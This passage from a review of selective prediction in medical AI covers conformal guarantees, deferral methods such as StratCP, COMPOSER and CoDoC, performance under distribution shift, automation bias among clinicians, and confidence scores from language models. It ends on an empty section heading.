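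The proof assumes that the new patient and the 99 calibration patients are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The score of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so in 90% of cases it is among the lowest 90 and the set includes the true diagnosis.

This guarantee applies to all patients together, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the software decides. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients get a single diagnosis and 300 get several. If all 100 sets that miss the true diagnosis are among the 700, the software is wrong in 14% of the cases it decides. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky sample can produce sets that miss the true diagnosis too often. With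 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, about one sample in twenty gives sets that include the true diagnosis less than 85% of the time.

An average over all patients can also hide poor results for one disease. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, calibrated several conformal methods on one collection of skin images and tested them on two others. In one test, the prediction sets from an existing method included the true diagnosis for 96.4% of the images it did not refer, but for only 77.0% of those showing actinic keratosis, a lesion that can become cancerous.

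Their own method uses validation data to identify such diagnoses, then sets a looser cutoff for each one on separate calibration images. This raised the figure for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. The looser cutoffs can only make the sets larger, so more patients may have several possible diagnoses. Akhtar and Tanveer also state that their guarantee does not extend to the shifted collections, where their only evidence is the test results.

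### StratCP: separate guarantees for decided and referred patients

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a 2026 method that gives one guarantee for patients whose cases a model decides and another for those it refers to clinicians. The first limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of the model's decisions that are wrong.

Suppose the prediction is that a brain tumour has a mutation in the IDH gene, which affects the diagnosis. For each new patient, StratCP computes a p-value, which is small if few calibration patients without the mutation had a score as high as the new patient's. It then selects patients with small p-values. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this kind of selection can select k of m patients if the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. With 100 patients and 20 selected, the cutoff is 0.01, so at most about one of the 100 would pass it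 wrongly, which is 5% of the 20 selected.

The remaining patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a conformal cutoff based on everyone would exclude their true diagnoses too often. StratCP applies the same selection rule to the calibration patients and calculates the cutoff only from those it would have referred. The clinician then gets a list of possible diagnoses that is meant to include the true one for 95% of referred patients. An optional step favours diagnoses that doctors would manage in similar ways.

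In a test with 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients with a false discovery rate of 4.8%, while ordinary conformal prediction selected 97.5 with a rate of 4.0%. For IDH mutations, StratCP's rate was 4.6%, while ordinary conformal prediction's was 9.6%, above the 5% limit. A third test involved identifying patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, who would survive at least 18 months. In that test, 95.4% of StratCP's selections were correct, compared with 77.7% for a rule based on the single most likely outcome.

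These results support the method when labelled calibration data from the clinic are available, as StratCP requires, but they do not show that a certificate from one hospital is valid at another. The false discovery rate is an average over repeated use, so the share of wrong calls in a particular group of patients can exceed 5%. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate savings of about $1,650 and 8.7 laboratory days each time a case of one type of glioma needs no molecular test. They leave prospective trials to future work.

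### What happens to a certificate after a shift

Priye and colleagues tested certificates under controlled shifts, using CLINC, a collection of customer-service queries. The models sort each query by what the customer wants, and some queries are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the available categories. The results are not clinical, but the researchers could change one thing at a time, which is seldom possible with hospital data.

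The researchers first made out-of-scope queries more common without changing the queries themselves, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same. When 30% of queries were out of scope, the old thresholds gave a retained accuracy of 75.3%, against a target of 90%. They then resampled the calibration data to match the new frequencies.

| Thresholds, with 30% of queries out of scope | Retained accuracy | Coverage |
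|---|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 75.3% | |
| Reweighted with known frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighted with estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Using known frequencies restored the accuracy, but the models decided fewer than half of the queries. Part of the reason is that resampling discards data. If 6.25% of the calibration queries are out of scope, as in the study's evaluation data, matching a rate of 30% means keeping all of those and only about 16% of the others, which leaves roughly a fifth of the original sample. With estimated frequencies, the models decided more queries but missed the target.

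The second shift left the queries unchanged and turned some of the models' confident correct answers into errors. This resembles what happens when a hospital defines a disease differently. Reweighting can't help, because the inputs are as common as before and every weight is one. When the change affected 5% of confident correct answers, new labels restored retained accuracy to 91.3%, with coverage of 51.7%. When it affected 10%, no threshold passed. More labels would probably not have helped, since at least a tenth of even the most confident answers were now wrong and the target allowed no more than that.

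Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that checked the labels of 5% of queries. After 2,000 checks, it had detected a 2.5% change of this kind in only 11.3% of runs. A hospital that compares a small sample of predictions with its own diagnoses could therefore use an unsafe threshold for a long time before noticing.

### Certified thresholds on unfamiliar tasks

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds under less tidy shifts, again outside medicine. They trained language models to choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a news article, and certified thresholds for a 10% error rate with 90% confidence. They then applied the thresholds to nine shifted test sets with three training runs each, for 27 tests in total.

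| Rule | Smaller model: tests above 10% error | Smaller model: average error | Larger model: tests above 10% error | Larger model: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 5 of 27 | 7.7% |
| Learned score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 3 of 27 | 4.8% |
| Conformal sets with one answer | 14 of 27 | 24.5% | 9 of 27 | 12.1% |

The learned score combines several measures, including the highest probability, its lead over the second-highest and the number of options. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the highest probability alone transfers badly between tasks with four options and tasks with 77. For the smaller model, switching to the learned score cut the failures from 15 to 5 with the same certification method. Even without a shift, 90% confidence allows a failure in about one test in ten, so the learned score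 came fairly close to meeting the guarantee.

A stricter rule did slightly better. The researchers certified one threshold on familiar data and another on two different tasks, and used whichever was stricter. The error rate then exceeded 10% in 3 tests for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. But they found this rule while analysing the results, so it needs a new test.

With the limit set at 5%, the full system never exceeded it, but only because it decided none of the shifted cases when using the smaller model and 1.4% when using the larger one. The thyroid system similarly avoided errors by sending 84% of images to the radiologist. On two of the test sets, the smaller model got 30–60% of even its most confident 5% of answers wrong, so no threshold could have made it both safe and useful there.

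### Which shifts can be repaired without new labels

A change in disease frequency is the easiest kind of change to correct, provided that each disease looks the same as before and the hospital knows the new frequencies. These might come from surveillance data or past records. Estimating them from the model's own predictions is riskier, as the RFMiD photographs showed.

A change in the mix of images can also be corrected for in principle, if a given image still has the same chance of showing disease. Importance weighting had mixed results in training the retinal models, but the developer can apply it to the calibration cases instead. This requires enough calibration cases that resemble the new patients, and it can't make up for kinds of images missing from the calibration data.

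*Toward reliable false discovery rate control in classification problems under distribution shift* (Borevskiy and Kertesz-Farkas, 2026) describes a third repair, for scores that have shifted. The method adjusts the new scores until the estimated scores of people without the disease line up with those in the training data. It needs no new diagnoses, and it reduced the bias in false discovery rates in tests on biomedical images. One version assumes that the distribution of scores for people without the disease keeps roughly the same shape, and another assumes the same for people with the disease. The Indian eye photographs would probably violate the first assumption, because the scores of healthy eyes had a long tail on the diseased side.

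If the relation between image and diagnosis changes, no method can correct for it without new labels or outside knowledge of the change, because the images alone do not reveal it. The hospital then needs its own diagnosed cases. By Priye and colleagues' figures, it would need about 300 to certify an error rate of at most 10%, if the true rate were 5% and the threshold retained 60% of cases.

A developer can also prepare for shifts. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, altered training images in many ways and trained a second network to recognise when the classifier's probabilities were unreliable. They wanted accurate probabilities, not just correct answers. If a patient has a 30% risk of lung cancer, "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor would want to know the risk. The predictions the system retained were better calibrated than those retained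 using ordinary confidence scores, including on images altered in ways not used in training. Fisch and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed for other shifts.

### Why unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An alarm for unfamiliar patients measures how far a new case is from the training data. It can use the image or measurements directly, or the network's internal representation of them. Unlike a confidence score, it does not have to depend on how sure the model is of its answer.

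How far a case is from the training data doesn't determine whether the model gets it wrong, though. A scan from a new machine can look unusual and still show an obvious tumour, and the model can misclassify a borderline case that looks like hundreds of training images.

When Saeed and colleagues ranked answers by distance from familiar data, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, essentially chance. Uncertainty scores reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81. The models found some unfamiliar tasks easy and gave confident wrong answers to some familiar-looking questions. Adding distance to the learned score made the system less reliable.

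Akhtar and Tanveer try to avoid this problem by testing several alarms on validation images and keeping the one that best predicts errors. The candidates include distance, low confidence, and disagreement between different wordings of the text descriptions that the model matches to images. But an alarm chosen on familiar images may not be the best one after a shift.

Alarms can also monitor a whole population of patients. Saeed and colleagues compared the frequency of each answer in 50 consecutive predictions with its earlier frequency. This detected 95–99% of changes in the frequency of the correct answers, which alarms based on confidence or distance missed. They set the alarm so that at most 5% of unshifted streams would trigger it. A hospital could run such a check without any diagnoses, but it would not show whether the disease had become more common or a new camera had changed the predictions,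 a confusion Roschewitz and colleagues warned about.

### A new reagent panel and a different period

*Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* shows how much this difference matters for accuracy. The study's distance score detected a change of reagents but not a change of period. Its classifier predicts whether a patient with acute myeloid leukaemia has a mutation in the NPM1 gene. Knowing this helps doctors choose early treatment, but confirming it in the laboratory can take weeks. The researchers trained the classifier on 172 Bordeaux patients treated in 2019 and 2020.

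They tested it on 156 patients measured with the same protocol between 2013 and 2018, and on 242 measured with a different panel of reagents. The mutation was about equally common in all three groups. The table gives the approximate results for one threshold. Coverage and retained accuracy can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Different panel | Different period |
|---|---|---|
| Full-coverage accuracy | 79% | 84% |
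| Correct predictions retained | about 60% | over 95% |
| Wrong predictions retained | about 20% | over 95% |
| Coverage | about 52% | over 95% |
| Retained accuracy | about 92% | about 84% |

The odds multiplier was about 3 for samples from the different panel and about 1 for samples from the different period, which looked much like the training samples. The retained predictions were therefore more accurate for the group with the larger visible change.

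Averaging the two groups hides this difference. Across both groups, 33% of the withheld predictions were wrong, compared with 13% of the retained ones. The researchers also chose the threshold using labelled samples from a fifth of the test patients, which a laboratory would not have on the day it changed its reagents. They suggest combining the alarm with the classifier's confidence and with quality checks.

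### COVID-19 patients over time

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) got better results over time with a score from the classifier itself. The researchers trained a network on quarterly batches of Mexican COVID-19 data and measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of uncertainty in each training period, then applied it to other periods. Macro F1 was consistently higher for patients below the threshold and hardly changed over time. Most errors were among the patients flagged for exceeding it.

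The threshold is set to flag 5% of patients in the training period, but it may flag a much larger share later. For example, if the network were wrong on 20% of patients, the flagged group would have to include more than 10% of all patients to contain most of the errors. Clinicians' workload could therefore grow even if accuracy among the remaining patients stays stable.

The flow cytometry and COVID-19 studies used different data, models and kinds of score, so they do not prove that dropout works better than distance for changes over time. Dropout can also fail completely, as it did on the Indian eye photographs at high referral rates.

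### COMPOSER: a sepsis warning that withholds its score

COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, is an alarm for unfamiliar patients that hospitals have used in practice. It predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and other data it receives every hour. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues trained it at one hospital system and tested it there and at another, using 515,720 patient records in all (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

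Before giving a risk score, COMPOSER compares the patient's data with two reference sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it computes the share of reference examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If this share is 5% or less for both sets, COMPOSER withholds the score and labels the case "indeterminate".

| | Hours withheld, patients without sepsis | Hours withheld, patients with sepsis |
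|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

COMPOSER withheld about half as many scores for hours with sepsis as for hours without. The developers chose the reference examples by how much data was missing and how wrong the model had been on them, and they gave more weight to catching sepsis than to avoiding false alarms, so distance from those examples may not fully explain the difference. A median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis had every relevant score withheld.

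In the imaging studies, a referred photograph goes to a clinician who has to read it, but COMPOSER alerts staff only when a risk score is high. A patient whose score is withheld gets ordinary care and no alert, so withholding a score works more like a negative prediction than a referral. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat these patients differently from those with a low score, and suggest ordering more tests as one option.

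At the second hospital system, COMPOSER produced about 78–86% fewer false alarms than a simpler network. That network also lacked COMPOSER's other special features, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of withholding scores. The intensive care figures are also hard to reconcile, because false alarms fell by 85.5% but positive predictive value rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. Both can be true only if correct alarms fell by a similar proportion, or if alarms were counted differently for the two figures.

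COMPOSER's AUROC in intensive care was slightly lower at the second hospital system (0.925) than at the first (0.953). Its positive predictive value fell much further, from 38.0% to 24.3%. About half of that drop came from sepsis being less common, and half from a higher rate of false alarms in hours without sepsis, so the alarm for unfamiliar patients did not prevent all of the loss.

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a later version that keeps the check for unfamiliar patients. When the risk score is in an uncertain range, a language model helps weigh sepsis against other conditions with similar symptoms.

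### What the hospital evaluation can show

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments in San Diego began using COMPOSER in December 2022. The study included 5,065 patients from the 705 days before and 1,152 from the 145 days after. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month and chose to notify a doctor about more than half of them.

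In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before COMPOSER was introduced and 9.5% afterwards. A statistical model that adjusted for season, severity, COVID-19 and other factors predicted that mortality would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The researchers estimate a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 lives saved. More than half of this estimated reduction comes from the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The observed fall of 0.8 points is small enough to be due to chance.

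Care also improved, with 53.4% of patients receiving the full set of recommended sepsis treatments, compared with a predicted 48.4%. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately, which is a plausible way the alerts could save lives. But nurses may have chosen that response for patients who were more obviously ill and would have been treated quickly anyway.

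A before-and-after study can't separate the effect of the software from everything else that changed at the same time. Both departments started using it together, so there was no comparison group from the same months. The fall in mortality was significant at one hospital but not at the other. Staff had also received training on sepsis alerts, which might have helped without the software.

The definition of sepsis is another possible problem, because it depends partly on doctors ordering blood cultures and giving antibiotics. If alerts led doctors to test and treat more people with mild infections, more of them would count as having sepsis, and mortality among sepsis patients would fall even if no lives were saved. Sepsis cases did rise, from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. But winter could also explain the rise, and the patients were about as ill as before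 on the reported measures, which is evidence against a large influx of mild cases.

The study provides no evidence on whether withholding scores helped, because COMPOSER withheld them the whole time it was in use. It also did not examine patients without sepsis, who would benefit from fewer false alarms. A trial could measure the effect of withholding scores by randomly assigning patients to COMPOSER with or without the check, then comparing missed sepsis, false alarms and deaths.

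## What clinicians do with the cases they are handed

Retained accuracy leaves out the referred patients, so a hospital also has to count the clinicians' decisions:

system accuracy = coverage × retained accuracy + referral rate × clinicians' accuracy on referred cases

Suppose clinicians are right on 85% of the referred cases in the worked example. Of 1,000 patients at the first hospital, the software gets 760 right and the clinicians get 170 of the 200 referred cases right, so system accuracy is 93.0%. Of 1,000 patients at the new hospital, the software gets 530 right and the clinicians get about 298 of the 350 referred cases right, so system accuracy is 82.8%. The gap between the hospitals is about 10 percentage points, compared with 15 when the model decides every case.

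| Clinicians' accuracy on referred cases | First hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| 70% | 90.0% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 93.0% | 82.8% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Model alone, nothing referred | 90.0% | 75.0% |

The model alone was right on 70% of the referred cases at the first hospital and 63% at the new one, so clinicians have to exceed those rates to improve on it. Even if they got every referred case right, overall accuracy at the new hospital would be only 88%, because they never see the 120 errors among the retained cases.

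A hospital should also compare the system with clinicians who read every case without the software. Suppose these clinicians would be right on 90% of the retained cases, which are easier, and on 85% of the rest. Their overall accuracy would be 89.0% at the first hospital and 88.3% at the new one. Compared with these clinicians, the same software would raise accuracy by 4 points at the first hospital and lower it by more than 5 at the new one, even though referral improves on the model's accuracy alone at both.

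*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared physicians, a model and a combination of the two at diagnosing acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, from chest X-rays. Physicians alone were 80.8% accurate and the model alone 84.7%. Accuracy was 86.9% when the model read the X-rays first and referred the ones it was unsure about to physicians. The model could decide up to 79% of cases this way. If it decided that many when accuracy was 86.9%, physicians must have been about 10 points more accurate than the model on the other 21%, although they were less accurate overall. However, the confidence intervals overlap (83.5–90.3% for the combination and 80.6–88.7% for the model).

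### Cases that are hard for both

The 85% in the formula has to be measured on referred cases. A clinician's average over all patients will usually be too high, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for doctors too. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues observed this with ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. Their dataset covers 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. The examinations were assessed by 66 doctors, with about 14 opinions on each.

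Doctors made more errors on the patients the model was less certain about, but their error rate rose less steeply than the model's. The model was more accurate than the doctors above some level of certainty and less accurate below it, which is why referral is useful.

Konuk and colleagues propose plotting the errors of both against coverage:

joint risk = model's errors / all cases + doctors' errors / all cases

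The system's error rate is one minus its accuracy. In the worked example, it is 4% + 3% = 7% at the first hospital. An ordinary risk–coverage curve can make referring almost everyone look best because it ignores what happens to referred patients. The joint curve has a lowest point. Beyond it, further referrals replace good decisions by the model with worse ones by doctors.

The best system did better than doctors or the model alone in every setting the researchers tested. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the F1 score rose by about 4% while doctors read 75% fewer cases. At unfamiliar hospitals, the model lost its advantage over doctors, and the best systems needed more doctors' readings. These results are somewhat optimistic because, for each model, the researchers reported the confidence score that gave the lowest joint risk at any threshold. A hospital would need diagnosed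 cases and doctors' opinions on them to find that threshold, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen using validation data may not carry over to unfamiliar patients.

Popat and Ive (2023), in *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, try to predict which cases clinicians will disagree on. In one of their datasets, several teams independently labelled hospital discharge notes for depression and disagreed on about 10% of them. The software combines the model's uncertainty with the expected disagreement among humans, and refers a case only if a human seems more likely than the model to be right, which improved the choice of referrals. Using a confidence score alone would send many of the disputed notes to a clinician who might do no better than the model.

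### CoDoC: choosing between the model and the clinician

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google and DeepMind, uses past decisions to learn when a clinician is more likely than the model to be right. This approach is called learning to defer. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

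For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's disease score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It does not use the image or change the model, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

The rule follows from what a referral would change. Take a score low enough for the model to answer "no disease". Referring patients with that score catches some sick people the model would have missed, but clinicians will also wrongly call some healthy people sick. If λ is the weight given to sensitivity, then

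advantage of referring at score z = λ × (share of all sick patients who have score z and whom clinicians catch) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have score z and whom clinicians call sick)

CoDoC refers the case if the advantage is positive. Suppose that, in a range of scores where the model predicts no disease, clinicians would catch 2% of all sick patients and wrongly flag 1% of all healthy ones. With equal weights, referring those cases is worthwhile. Where the model predicts disease, the calculation is reversed, and the gain is the false alarms that clinicians avoid. A change in the images or the clinicians could alter the rule, but a change in disease frequency alone would not, because the rule uses separate rates for sick and healthy patients.

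There may be few past cases at any one score, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. The researchers in the Vara simulation had instead chosen the thresholds directly. Smoothing did better than that method with fewer than 1,000 cases, but no better with large datasets.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain, two readers assess each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

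| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Here CoDoC referred cases to the full double-reading process. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of cancer detection, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%. Readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

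They also tested a form of shift by applying the breast cancer model to an American population it had not been trained on. The model became less accurate, but CoDoC still raised sensitivity by 6.9 points over a single radiologist (95% interval 0.4 to 13.2), with no significant loss of specificity. In a different setting, it raised specificity by 3.2 points and cut readings by 55%. However, the researchers had refitted the referral rule on 8,783 cases from the new population, including 139 cancers, rather than keeping the original threshold.

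Referral did not always help. In a test on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved the specificity of three commercial systems by 1.7 to 5.0 points at similar sensitivity, but it did not improve the other two. To see whether a better rule could have improved them, the researchers allowed up to ten separate referral ranges and fitted them to the test data itself. Even with this unfair advantage, they found almost no gain. Radiologists did better than these two systems at very few scores, so no rule based on the score alone could have helped much.

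All of these results come from old records. The calculations assume that clinicians decide referred cases as they did, or would have done, without the software. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research purely theoretical and note that none of it took place in real clinics.

### What has followed CoDoC

Other researchers have tried to refer fewer patients. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) had already added the model's uncertainty to a learned referral rule. For fluid around the lungs, this method reached an F1 score of 0.96 while referring 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the same kind of rule without the uncertainty.

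A more recent experiment gives the software a third option, to refer a case and show the clinician the model's answer. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. On average, the model was 92.0% accurate, radiologists without assistance 91.9%, and radiologists with assistance 92.3%. A rule that chose between the model and unaided radiologists was no more accurate than the model alone, at 92.0%. With the third option, accuracy was 97.5% and the software referred 38% of cases.

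That is a very large gain for readers who differ by less than half a point on average. A version of the rule that was given only the type of finding, such as an enlarged heart, did as well as any other. Without the image or the model's score, it must have learned which reader to prefer for each finding. Sun and colleagues also pooled the opinions of different radiologists into one, which removes differences that a real hospital would have to deal with. In their two larger collections, the model's answers and the assisted readings are simulated, so the result needs to be tested on more real readings.

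### Telling clinicians that the model has deferred

Most of these studies assume that clinicians read a case the same way whether or not the AI has deferred it to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with people identifying wildlife in images. Telling participants that the AI had deferred affected their accuracy, and showing them the AI's prediction had a distinct effect.

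*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 259 clinicians in nine American states. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. Withholding doubtful predictions is meant to prevent this.

The clinicians assessed written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have several of them or none. For each cause, the clinicians estimated how likely it was and decided whether to give the matching treatment (antibiotics, diuretics or steroids). A panel of at least four physicians had determined the correct diagnoses from the full medical records.

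Each clinician reviewed nine cases, the first three without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions on the other six, and 134 to see only some. Where the software withheld a prediction, the second group read that the model "defers to you". Before starting, they had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Three of the six cases included at least one wrong prediction.

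The table covers only the conditions that the withholding rule picked out, and the model got nearly all of them wrong. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Conditions missed when present | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| Conditions diagnosed when absent | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |

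Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 10 points, and withholding those predictions recovered most of the loss. A 2026 revision of the study, which uses a different statistical model, gives accuracies of 63% at baseline, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% with those predictions withheld.

But the clinicians made different errors when they knew the model had deferred. They missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% without AI, though this increase could be due to chance. They also missed treatment for 42% of the conditions that needed it, compared with 31% without AI. This increase was statistically significant, and it was largest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. In acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one.

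Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the instructions. Conditions with a visible prediction may also have come to mind more easily than those without. The clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.17 without AI) and may have reasoned about them differently. The experiment can't separate these causes.

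The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any difference between them and the cases with AI. The comparison between the two groups that saw AI is more reliable because the groups were assigned at random. The wrong predictions also came from only 23 patients. And clinicians may decide less carefully on written cases than at the bedside, because no patient is at risk.

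The withholding rule matters more for a hospital with shifted data. The researchers built it from the true diagnoses, so it withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of what it withheld was correct. A real confidence score does much worse. In the worked example, 63% of the predictions referred at the new hospital were correct, and the threshold withheld only 52% of the wrong ones. If clinicians were 64% accurate when the software withheld a wrong prediction and 56% accurate when it showed one, they would average about 60% across those cases. Withholding would then recover only about four of the ten lost points, and clinicians would also lose the help of many correct predictions.

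### Relying on the predictions that remain

In some products, the software alone decides the retained cases. In others, as in this experiment, a clinician sees the retained predictions and decides. A clinician who checks every prediction could correct the confident errors that referral misses, but automation bias makes this less likely.

Less experienced clinicians may be at greater risk. *Automation bias in medicine* found that wrong automated diagnoses lowered doctors' accuracy and that less expert doctors agreed with the software more often. Doctors' confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In the respiratory study, wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 21 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 6 points among physicians, although the researchers did not test this difference for significance.

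The figures in the 2026 revision show roughly when predictions stop helping clinicians. Correct predictions raised treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%, and wrong ones lowered it from 62% to 50%. At the first hospital in the worked example, 5% of the retained predictions are wrong, and showing them would add about 4 points to clinicians' accuracy. At the new hospital, 18.5% are wrong, and the gain would be about 2 points. The gain falls to zero when 29% are wrong. A third of the retained predictions on the RFMiD eye photographs were wrong, so by this estimate clinicians there would have done better without them. The calculation assumes that eye doctors respond to predictions as the hospital clinicians did, which no study has tested.

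Referral might make the problem worse. A clinician who knows that the software passes on its doubtful cases has a reason to trust its other predictions, and that trust could be misplaced at a new hospital. The respiratory study could not detect this effect because every prediction its second group saw was correct.

### When a shift brings more work

In the system formula, clinicians' accuracy stays the same whatever the referral rate. At the new hospital, clinicians must read 35 cases per 100 patients instead of 20, which is 75% more work. The thyroid system referred 84 of every 100 images to clinicians.

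If the extra work lowered clinicians' accuracy on referred cases from 85% to 75%, system accuracy at the new hospital would fall from 82.8% to about 79%. The hospital could instead limit clinicians to 20 cases per 100 and use the model's answers for the other 15. If it chose those 15 at random, system accuracy would be about the same, because the model is right on only 63% of the cases it refers.

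Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that human accuracy never changes. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. Their simulated experts improve over the first cases and then tire. One starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and eventually declines towards 50%. The software counts the cases the expert has read and learns when another referral is worth the added fatigue. At the same coverage, it was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue.

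*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses chest X-rays from Stanford to simulate a radiologist who tires over the working week. The adaptive method referred fewer cases as the radiologist tired, while a standard one referred at an almost constant rate.

Both studies simulated clinician fatigue, so they show that software can adapt to fatigue of a known form, but not how quickly real radiologists tire. Referring fewer cases also works only if the model is a good substitute for the clinician. The Stanford experiment trained and tested its model on patients from the same hospital. If the model were moved to another hospital, clinicians would be busiest when it was least reliable, and software that reduced their workload would leave more patients to the model.

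## Language models that answer medical questions

The models described so far choose from a fixed list of diagnoses and give each one a probability. A language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer questions that its developers didn't list in advance. But a written answer doesn't come with a probability for each diagnosis, so the software has to get a confidence score some other way.

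### Where the confidence score comes from

One source of a confidence score is the probability that the model computes for every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the software can take the probabilities of the letters A to E, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the highest as the confidence score, as with an ordinary classifier. For a written answer, the software can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each candidate diagnosis, then divide each product by the sum of the products for all candidates.

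Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point out that a probability reconstructed from a text-writing model describes a string of text, not the decision. For instance, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, but the model would split the probability between them. Tang and Chen trained another model to score a list of possible answers directly. Its answers were about as accurate as the text-writing model's, and its probabilities matched observed accuracy much better. The two models also differed in training, so direct scoring may not explain the whole improvement.

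The software can also run the same question through the model several times, with some randomness or with different instructions, and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers are "pneumonia", the score is 0.8. As with an ensemble of image classifiers, an error that every run repeats still gets a high score.

A third option is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a prompt that requests an integer between 0 and 100. This works even when a company does not release token probabilities, but the model generates the number as it does any other text. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that most safety-critical errors came with high stated confidence. In Managed Healthcare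 Executive (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange described models that give the same confidence score to a textbook case and to a patient outside the conditions in which the models were validated.

A developer can set a threshold on any of the three scores. The developer could also certify that threshold on calibration cases, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes for any uncertainty score, though the guarantee again requires new patients to be similar to those in the calibration cases. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that these scores' reliability depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question, so a threshold that is safe in one specialty may not be safe in another.

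The fourth method gives the model an explicit option to abstain. The model either answers or abstains, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can only change the instructions or the training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that training matters because a scoring rule that treats errors and abstentions alike rewards guessing. Penalising errors more than abstentions makes it worthwhile to abstain when the model is unsure. As in Chow's rule, the larger the penalty, the more confident the model should be before it answers.

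### Missing information as a kind of shift

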